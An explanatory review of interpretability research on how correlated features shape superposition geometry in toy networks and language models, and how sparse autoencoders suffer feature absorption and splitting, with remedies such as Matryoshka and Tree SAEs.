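Elhage and colleagues varied the firing probability of three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another.

| Approximate firing probability | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
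| Above 0.5 | Close to principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most. The best a linear network can do is keep the first m of them.

Merging probably becomes worthwhile because it leaves more room between the pairs. At a firing probability of 0.05, two or more of the three pairs are active in only 0.7% of samples, so crowding does little harm, but at 0.5, two or more are active in half of all samples.

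These thresholds shouldn't be applied directly to language models. The SAE latents discussed earlier fire on well under 1% of tokens on average, which would put most features far below the point where merging starts. But a language model has many groups of features, so several groups can be active at once even if each is rare. The correlations in this experiment are also as strong as they can be, whereas most correlations in text are partial.

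### Taking the correlations from text

Prieto and colleagues took their correlations from real text, in a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of these words appear in a passage of 20 consecutive records, each a line or paragraph. The training set has about 1.6 million samples.

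The features are therefore known, as in other toy models, but their frequencies and correlations come from Wikipedia. The network is the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with every word equally important. A feature always has strength 1 when present, which makes it much easier for correlated features to improve one another's reconstruction.

Suppose "Los" and "Angeles" always occurred together. A network could store both in one dimension, using vectors that point the same way and each have a squared length of 1/2. When the words are present, the output for "Los" is 1/2 from "Los" plus 1/2 from "Angeles", which adds up to 1. When they are absent, it is 0. The output is correct in both cases, even without a ReLU. In the merged pairs of Elhage and colleagues, the two features' strengths varied separately, so the network lost the difference between them.

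The same argument applies to larger groups. The output for feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i}(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. If we leave out the ReLU for now and subtract each feature's mean so that the bias drops out, the best linear network projects the data onto its first m principal components.

If all the variation in the data lies within those m components, the reconstruction is exact. The signal and the interference must therefore add up to xᵢ, so the interference has to be

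Σ_{j≠i}(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The interference is proportional to the feature and adds exactly what is missing from the feature's own signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The condition is that the data's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together, has rank at most m.

Real text only approximates this condition, because a limited number of topics explain much, but not all, of which words occur together. Some error remains outside the m components and can produce small positive outputs for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these outputs, so one network can use both constructive interference and filtering.

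Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours constructive interference. A network that relies on filtering needs directions of length about 1, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features it represents, or about n if it represents all n features. The linear solution's squared weights add up to exactly m, the trace of the projection matrix WᵀW, which has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 1,000. In the "Los Angeles" example, they are 2 and 1.

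### Circles and pairs in a small example

Prieto and colleagues first trained networks on twelve synthetic features with a correlation pattern like that of the months. For each sample, the generator picks a point on a circle and makes features near that point more likely to be present. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. Six dimensions are just enough to store all twelve features in antipodal pairs. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network mostly stored them this way and used the ReLU to filter the interference. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

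The features in this example are not sparse, however. With the generator's default settings, each one is present in about 36% of samples, so about four of the twelve are active at a time. In Elhage and colleagues' experiment, all three pairs merged at this level of sparsity. The example shows that the amount of room determines which of the two strategies the network uses for common features, but the balance could be different for rare ones.

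### What the network learned from Wikipedia

In WikiText-103, January appears with December and February more often than with August. Prieto and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the month directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. PCA on the word data alone produced the same circle. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they appear with.

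They then trained a linear readout to recover the months from the network's compressed activations. It reached an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect recovery. Since no two months were perpendicular, this meets their definition of *linear superposition*, in which a feature's direction overlaps with others but a linear readout can still recover it. In *non-linear superposition*, recovering a feature requires a non-linear function such as a ReLU.

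The circle is weaker evidence of constructive interference than it looks, because the first two principal components would still show a circle if the twelve directions were almost perpendicular, with tiny overlaps that shrank as months got further apart. The high R² also suggests that the months take up many more than two dimensions. We couldn't work out so accurately from two numbers which of the twelve months appear in a passage, unless the months nearly always occurred in the same combinations. The plot therefore shows that correlation sets the order of the overlaps, but it doesn't show how large they are.

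Words connected with the Beatles provide more direct evidence that interference helps. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames have R² values above 0.5 on validation data, but the network barely reconstructs any of these words when it is the only word in the input. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction of "Beatles", compared with the word on its own, in 81% of the validation samples that contain it. The same percentage holds for "Christmas", although the network can partly reconstruct "Christmas" alone, with an output of about 0.2. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that appears alongside other weather terms, context helps in every sample.

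This help has a drawback, because the network reconstructs a word partly from its context. A passage that mentions Lennon and McCartney probably mentions the Beatles too. When it doesn't, the ReLU and a negative bias keep the output for "Beatles" near zero, but the same bias makes the word harder to reconstruct in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues found clusters by topic even among words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, so a meaningful position doesn't guarantee that the network stores a word accurately.

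In a network with 800 dimensions, a word counted as recovered if its R² was at least 0.5. By this measure, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell below the threshold. Most recoverable words therefore still needed the ReLU, so constructive interference adds to the earlier account of superposition without replacing it. The 522 words are also fewer than the 800 dimensions, so the network could in principle have given each of them its own perpendicular direction. The count doesn't show that linear superposition stored more recoverable words than there were dimensions.

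The effect of network size fits the theory better. Topic clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Different groups of words also lost their structure at different sizes. As the network grew, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in order. A single network can therefore arrange one group much as the standard toy model would and another by correlation.

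### From word counts to language models

Each sample in BOWS covers 20 lines or paragraphs, while a language model's activation belongs to one token. Features interfere when they are active in the same activation, so features in BOWS can interfere if they occur anywhere in the same passage. Longer passages make the correlations stronger. When Prieto and colleagues lengthened the passages, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output. A language model's activation carries information about earlier text, but it needn't record every word in the last 20 paragraphs.

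The training task is also different, because BOWS trains the network to reconstruct every word in the passage, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. Prieto and colleagues also found topic clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, but they trained it to predict which words had already appeared in the text, so it was still learning something close to a bag of words. This result shows that the geometry doesn't depend on the simple autoencoder, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction would produce the same geometry.

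Both networks also use the same matrix to read words in and to write them out, so each feature is stored and detected along the same direction. With separate matrices, a linear network could stretch or skew all its stored directions and undo the change in its readout without changing the output. Correlation would then not determine the angles between stored features. Weight decay would rule out some of these arrangements, but Prieto and colleagues leave networks with separate matrices to future work.

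The most useful follow-up is *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which studied word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, using co-occurrences within 16 words. Months formed a circle here too, so the circle doesn't depend on counting co-occurrences across 20 paragraphs.

Their explanation starts from a matrix of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than expected by chance. The embeddings approximately encode the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, each row of the months' part of the matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. If the entries also fall smoothly with distance, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are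 the sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves add ripples outside the plane of the circle, and Prieto and colleagues also found such a ripple in their month directions.

Karkada and colleagues then tested how much the circle depends on months occurring together. They replaced every month-to-month entry in the matrix with the value it would have if the months occurred independently. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left "May" out of the PCA because of its other meaning). The information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not.

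The months seem to get their arrangement from a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects a large number of words. Changing only the correlations among the months barely disturbs this arrangement. In a vocabulary of 25,000 words, pairs of months make up 144 of the 625 million entries in the co-occurrence matrix. A model of correlation that specifies only which months occur together would leave out most of the reason for their geometry.

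The theory also matches a language model reasonably well. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January", and the activations formed a circle with similarities close to the predicted ones. They made comparable predictions for historical years and the locations of US states. However, they didn't retrain Gemma on text with different correlations, so this doesn't show what caused the circle. Their theory also doesn't describe how context changes a representation. For example, the circle became rounder from layer to layer when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

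### Circles with other causes

Structured arrangements also appear when features aren't correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of large US cities to predict the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any other two. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the map coordinates in the city embeddings reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing just those coordinates reduced it to 22%.

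Prieto and colleagues call these *value-coding* features, because each stores a quantity such as a latitude. The words in BOWS are *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is present. Networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) also learn circles without correlated inputs, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. We therefore can't determine from a circle alone whether it reflects the statistics of the data or stores a number the network uses.

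*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes two versions of the usual view of feature directions. The simpler version holds that any set of nearly perpendicular directions works, while the more sophisticated one holds that the correlations between features determine all the structure that matters. The months are a good counterexample to the simpler version and, at least for toy networks, the city map is a counterexample to the more sophisticated one.

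For language models, the dispute is mostly about weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found both arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They treat each circle as a single two-dimensional feature, because no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. They also report experiments in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circles to answer questions such as which month comes a given number of months after another. This would make the circle useful for a calculation, as in modular addition. In BOWS, by contrast, the circle consists of twelve one-dimensional features that correlation has arranged in order.

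Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, dispute that Llama-3.1-8B uses the circle of months to do the arithmetic. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They tested this by copying the relevant part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum. The model then gave the intermediate number, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100), and it never answered with a month. The model combined the two inputs at layer 18, but the circle of months appeared reliably only from about layer 22 at the position where the model gives its answer.

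This removes one reason to think the circle exists for arithmetic, but it isn't direct evidence that correlation produced it. The model still has to identify August before it can add 6, and it may use the circle for that. The result also comes from only one model, and other models may solve these problems differently.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the points between weekdays on the circle have meaning. If the circle stored a continuous value, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday. The researchers moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations from an early layer around the circle at a steady speed. The model's output changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly between them, which suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of this effect came from the tokens for the weekday names, but a weaker effect remained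 when the researchers excluded them.

Mentioning a clock time did little to fill the gaps between weekdays. It moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the weekday's activation halfway towards its neighbour along the circle hardly changed the answer. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

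These results count against Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the weekday circle represents time continuously. They fit better with seven presence-coding features whose order comes from correlations in the data, as in BOWS. But a network could also have learned to arrange seven discrete states in a circle because their order was useful, so correlation is the more likely explanation but isn't established. Weekdays are also well suited to discrete states, since English has a word for each day but none for the points between them.

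## What goes wrong when one feature implies another?

Besides changing how a network arranges its features, correlation can change what an SAE recovers, even from a network that gives every feature its own perpendicular direction. The simplest case is a hierarchy, in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does. A standard SAE can then reach a lower training loss if the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present and the child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as its own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this effect "feature absorption".

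### A latent that misses "short"

To find cases where a latent fails to fire, we need to know when it should. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, which is easy to check and which Gemma-2-2B identifies reliably. They gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, kept the rest for testing, and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe's direction.

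In one public SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean it fires on every such word and nothing else. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, the SAE uses latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short".

The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the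 probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test.

This result is also evidence about whether language models have hierarchical features, which counts of SAE latents could not settle. The activation for "short" contains the "starts with S" signal, and the model uses it. In this case the model represents the parent feature when the child feature is present, and the gap comes from the SAE.

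### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let p and c be the directions of a parent feature and its child, perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 15% of samples and with the child in 5%, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs. If each feature has its own latent, one latent fires when the parent occurs alone and two fire when both features occur. The average number of active latents (L0) is 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the average sum of activations (the L1 penalty) is also 0.25.

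Now suppose that the child's latent has the direction (p + c)/√2 and the parent's latent fires only when the parent is alone. A sample with both features needs just one latent, firing with strength √2, and the reconstruction is still exact. The average L0 falls to 0.20, and the L1 penalty falls to 0.15 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.22. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty without adding reconstruction error.

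Most SAEs have separate encoder and decoder weights, so the parent's latent can be inactive when the child feature is also present. Its encoder direction can be p − c, which gives an activation of 1 for the parent alone and 0 for both features together, while its decoder direction remains p. The SAE of Cunningham and colleagues uses the same matrix to encode and decode, so it can't reproduce this pattern exactly.

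Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | p − δc | p |
| Child's | c | c + δp |

When both features are present, the parent's latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child's with strength 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for any δ. If P₁ is the probability that the parent occurs alone and P₂ the probability that both occur, the sum of activations averages

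P₁ + P₂(2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training has a reason to increase absorption at every step, whenever the child occurs at all.

In the proof, the child's decoder vector grows longer as it absorbs the parent, which overstates the saving. If every decoder vector has length 1, as in many SAEs, the child's latent must fire with strength √(1 + δ²) to compensate. In the example, the penalty then falls to 0.22 rather than 0.20. It still falls with every increase in δ, so the conclusion holds. Both latents stay active until δ reaches 1 and the parent's latent switches off, so L0 falls only at that point.

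The proof covers only this one family of weights. It shows that an SAE with separate latents can always improve by absorbing a little, but it doesn't show that full absorption is the best possible solution.

### Why independent data hides the problem

If the two features kept the same frequencies, 20% for the parent and 5% for the child, but were independent, the child would occur with its parent in 1% of samples and alone in 4%.

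| Features present | Share of samples if the child implies the parent | Share if independent | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed | Squared error, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 76% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 15% | 19% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 5% | 1% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Child only | 0% | 4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the merged latent fires and rebuilds p + c when only c is present, which adds 0.04 to the average squared error. The L1 penalty also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.26, because the merged latent fires with strength √2 on samples where a plain child latent would fire with strength 1. L0 falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, but this would outweigh the added error only if the L0 penalty had a coefficient above 4. With any coefficient above 1, leaving a feature out would already give a lower loss than firing a latent for it.

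Training on independent features therefore does not reward an SAE for absorption, and a test on such data would suggest that the method works. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four features in perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. An SAE trained on this data absorbed the first feature's direction into the second feature's latent, but still recovered the two remaining independent features perfectly.

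These features were not in superposition, since four perpendicular directions fit easily into 50 dimensions. Absorption is therefore a separate problem from interference, and giving the network more dimensions wouldn't prevent it.

The features in this experiment always had strength 1, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, they found partial absorption:

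| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent seems to supply about 0.78 of the parent's direction regardless of the parent's true strength, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. When the parent's true strength is 0.75, the child's latent already covers all of it, so the parent's latent stays off. A researcher reading the parent's latent would see the parent at roughly a fifth of its true strength or not at all.

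An SAE can learn a weaker form of absorption even when the implication isn't strict. In another experiment, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's occurrences. When both features were present with strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.67. The proof doesn't cover this case, because absorption now causes errors whenever the child appears without the parent.

Removing the L1 penalty did not prevent absorption either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of samples, here an average of two per sample. The data had twelve features, with an average of 2.14 present per sample. A separate latent for each feature would have exceeded the limit, while absorption reduced the average number of active latents needed to 1.90. We would therefore expect absorption at this limit, and the experiment does not show whether it would also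 occur with a looser one.

### How common absorption is in language models

The "short" example could be an oddity, so Chanin and colleagues built a metric to count similar cases. They first found the latents that together detect a given letter by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on, keeping an extra latent if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the full probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents.

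For each of these words, they estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's score for the correct letter compared with the other letters. The word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest contribution has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and contributes at least 1.0 more than the next largest. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

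This method probably underestimates absorption. It misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive, and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that a fairly wide range of values would work about as well.

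They applied the metric to the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama SAEs included L1 and TopK designs. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied a lot between letters, and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

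In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later applied the first-letter test to a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the SAE had an absorption rate of 0.49. By Chanin and colleagues' definition, that would mean the first-letter latents miss about half of the words they should detect because more specific latents fire instead.

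Changing the sparsity doesn't remove the problem. In very sparse SAEs, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and in less sparse SAEs the reverse was true. No SAE latent performed as well as the linear probe. Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, but the experiment doesn't establish it as the cause.

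A latent can look like a reliable detector when we inspect the examples on which it fires most strongly, because those examples don't include the cases it misses. This matters most if someone uses the latent to monitor a model for bias or deception, where the missed cases are the important ones.

Spelling is an unusual case, however, because each letter is the parent of thousands of words and every word follows the rule. Evidence for absorption among more meaningful features consists mainly of single examples. Bussmann and colleagues found one in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent.

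### Feature splitting

Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first described in SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. In one example, a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In another example, a latent for mathematical text split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

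Chanin and colleagues found an SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B in which one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Together the two latents cover the letter, so a probe that uses both is clearly better than one that uses either alone. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of split fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and interpret. Absorption differs because one latent still seems to cover the whole category, but it has arbitrary exceptions.

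*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a special case of splitting. After absorption, the parent's latent effectively means "the parent, but none of the children that have their own latents". In the earlier example, the two latents stand for "parent without child" and "child", which never occur together, so the SAE has replaced a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories.

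The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours merging a feature with the one it implies. Suppose every punctuation mark is a comma, a period or a question mark. An SAE with one latent for "punctuation" and one for each mark would need two active latents at every punctuation mark. With three merged latents, such as "punctuation and comma", it would need only one active latent at each mark, and three latents in total instead of four.

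Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. In one view, the split latents are the model's real features, which lie close together, and a small SAE merges them because it has too few latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a set of true features. A later, more cautious update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported interpretable features but no clear evidence that they were the true ones, and described this lack of evidence as less surprising given feature splitting. In the opposing view, the model has a smaller number of basic features, and the sparsity objective makes larger SAEs combine them.

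Leask and colleagues tested these views by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, mostly trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent must contain information the smaller SAE lacks. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably already represents that information. Latents without a close match in the smaller SAE tended to contain new information. Compared with the SAE with 768 latents, the one with 1,536 had 657 latents of this kind, including one for the phrase "make sure".

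Many of the other latents were more specific versions of latents in the smaller SAE. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which simple splitting wouldn't explain. Larger SAEs therefore capture missing features and also represent known ones differently.

Leask and colleagues tested whether these specific latents were combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled latents in an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

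We would expect this if the Einstein latent had absorbed several parents, since Einstein was a famous scientist born in Germany. But the model could still have a single Einstein feature. Networks can place correlated features close together, as they did with the words in Prieto and colleagues' experiments, so an Einstein feature might point partly towards science and Germany. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and much of the rest could be specific to individual latents.

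In the punctuation example, activations alone couldn't show whether the parent feature, "punctuation", has its own direction, or what that direction is. If every punctuation mark is exactly one of three kinds, and strengths don't vary, the activations contain only three vectors: punctuation plus comma, punctuation plus period, and punctuation plus question mark. We could add any vector to the "punctuation" direction and subtract it from the other three without changing these sums. We would need samples in which the parent occurs alone, or evidence that later layers use a direction shared by all three.

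Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. This is reasonable for splitting, where a finer description can be as accurate as a coarser one, but less satisfying for absorption, where a latent's description might be "female words except Lily and Sue", which is odd at any level of detail.

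### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to preserve the general latents by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs. The smallest uses only the first group of latents, the next uses the first two groups, and so on up to the full set. Each one must reconstruct the input without help from the latents outside it, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

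Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

In the worked example, suppose the smallest SAE contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If the parent's latent fires when both features are present, the SAE rebuilds p and misses only c, for a squared error of 1. If the latent does not fire, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average squared error, while the reduction in the sparsity penalty is negligible at a coefficient like the 0.00003 in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment. The smallest SAE can still lower its error by tilting the parent's latent towards the child, which it has no other way to represent. The next section covers this effect, called feature hedging.

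Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on a tree of 20 synthetic features in 20 dimensions. In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly, and its parent latents kept firing. Nesting may not account for all of the improvement, however, because only the Matryoshka SAE's listed settings include an adjustment of sparsity towards the true L0 of about 1.23.

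The results on Gemma-2-2B are more important. The Matryoshka SAE had 65,536 latents, as many as the BatchTopK SAE, but organized them into five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048.

| Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | about 50% longer |

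With the Matryoshka SAE, absorption fell by about 90% and explained variance fell by two percentage points. At larger values of L0, the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of other designs. The Matryoshka SAE also did better than other designs when researchers removed one concept's latents and checked whether other concepts were affected. On most of these tests, its scores held steady or improved with more latents, while those of other designs often fell.

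The absorption test suits this design well because first letters are common, general properties that the smallest SAE is likely to represent. A rarer parent might not be among the first 2,048 latents, and the nested objective would then protect it less from absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also raises the concern that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity. A general latent that appears in only some runs is weak evidence of a feature in the model.

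### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents but doesn't record which specific latents belong under which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build those links into the SAE. They arrange the latents in two or four layers and assign each one either to a parent in a lower layer or to a root that is always on. The SAE sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active:

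f*_child = f_child if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise

This rules out the pattern in full absorption, where the child's latent fires and the parent's does not, but only for pairs that the SAE has linked. If the latent for "short" were attached to the root instead of to "starts with S", it could still absorb the direction for that letter.

As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer must reconstruct the input using only itself and the layers below it. If a latent has not fired for 10 million tokens during training, the SAE moves it to a parent with a large accumulated error. Such a parent either fires often or reconstructs its samples badly.

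Cao and colleagues also criticise the usual way of finding hierarchies after training, which treats one latent as the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the samples where the other does. A latent that fires very often can pass this test as the parent of almost any other. One latent in their study fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet it fires on every sample where many more specific latents do. Another fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counts as its child under this test.

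They therefore also train a probe to predict when the child's latent fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be similar to the probe's. The "time" latent meets this second condition for its genuine children but not for the political one. Much of the earlier evidence on hierarchy relies on latents that fire together, so it may include similar mismatches.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs performed similarly on absorption and splitting, and both were clearly better than TopK. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other two, so it avoided the loss of accuracy that Bussmann and colleagues reported for nesting. A fourth design, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, had the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting, so good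 reconstruction does not reliably show that an SAE has preserved a hierarchy.

Many more parent-child pairs satisfied both conditions in the Tree SAE than in the other designs. We should give this result less weight than the absorption scores, because Cao and colleagues designed both the measure and the SAE around those conditions. The probe is also trained on the child latent's own firing, so it tests whether the two latents are consistent with each other, not whether the language model has that hierarchy. The Tree SAE's main drawback is that many of its latents never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree. Some linked pairs still fail the second condition.

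*C²R* (2026) instead attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that are applied to each sample separately, and adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples. It reports less of both problems and no worse reconstruction. All of these remedies change the SAE's training objective and not just its size or sparsity, which makes sense if absorption follows from the objective, as the proof suggests.

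### A formula for when children merge

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for what they also call absorption, though they mean something different by it. In their generator, a family of features shares a parent direction v of length 1. Child i has the direction v + αrᵢ, where rᵢ is its own perpendicular direction and α sets how distinctive it is. If k children are active, the activation is

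x = kv + α Σ rᵢ

An SAE could use one latent for each active child, which reconstructs x exactly and costs λk, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. Or it could use a single latent for v, which costs only λ but loses everything that distinguishes the children, for a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.31 with five. With only one active child, the single parent latent is never the better choice, because it does not reduce the number of latents used and it loses information.

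Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean using the parent latent alone. Chanin and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the case of "short", where the child's latent takes over the parent's direction and fires by itself. In HiPACE's terms, a latent with the direction v + αrᵢ that fires by itself is child coding, the alternative to absorption. Only one child was present in the "short" case too, so the formula would rule out HiPACE's kind of absorption there at any penalty. Zhang and colleagues list Chanin and colleagues' version as a separate notion that their own theorem doesn't predict.

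On HiPACE's own synthetic data, the formula matched all 30 combinations of family size and α to within about 5%. This agreement was close to guaranteed, because the check compared the same two quantities as the formula, sample by sample, without training an SAE. In a better test, using trained TopK SAEs, the switch between the two strategies came within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. All four failures were in the largest families.

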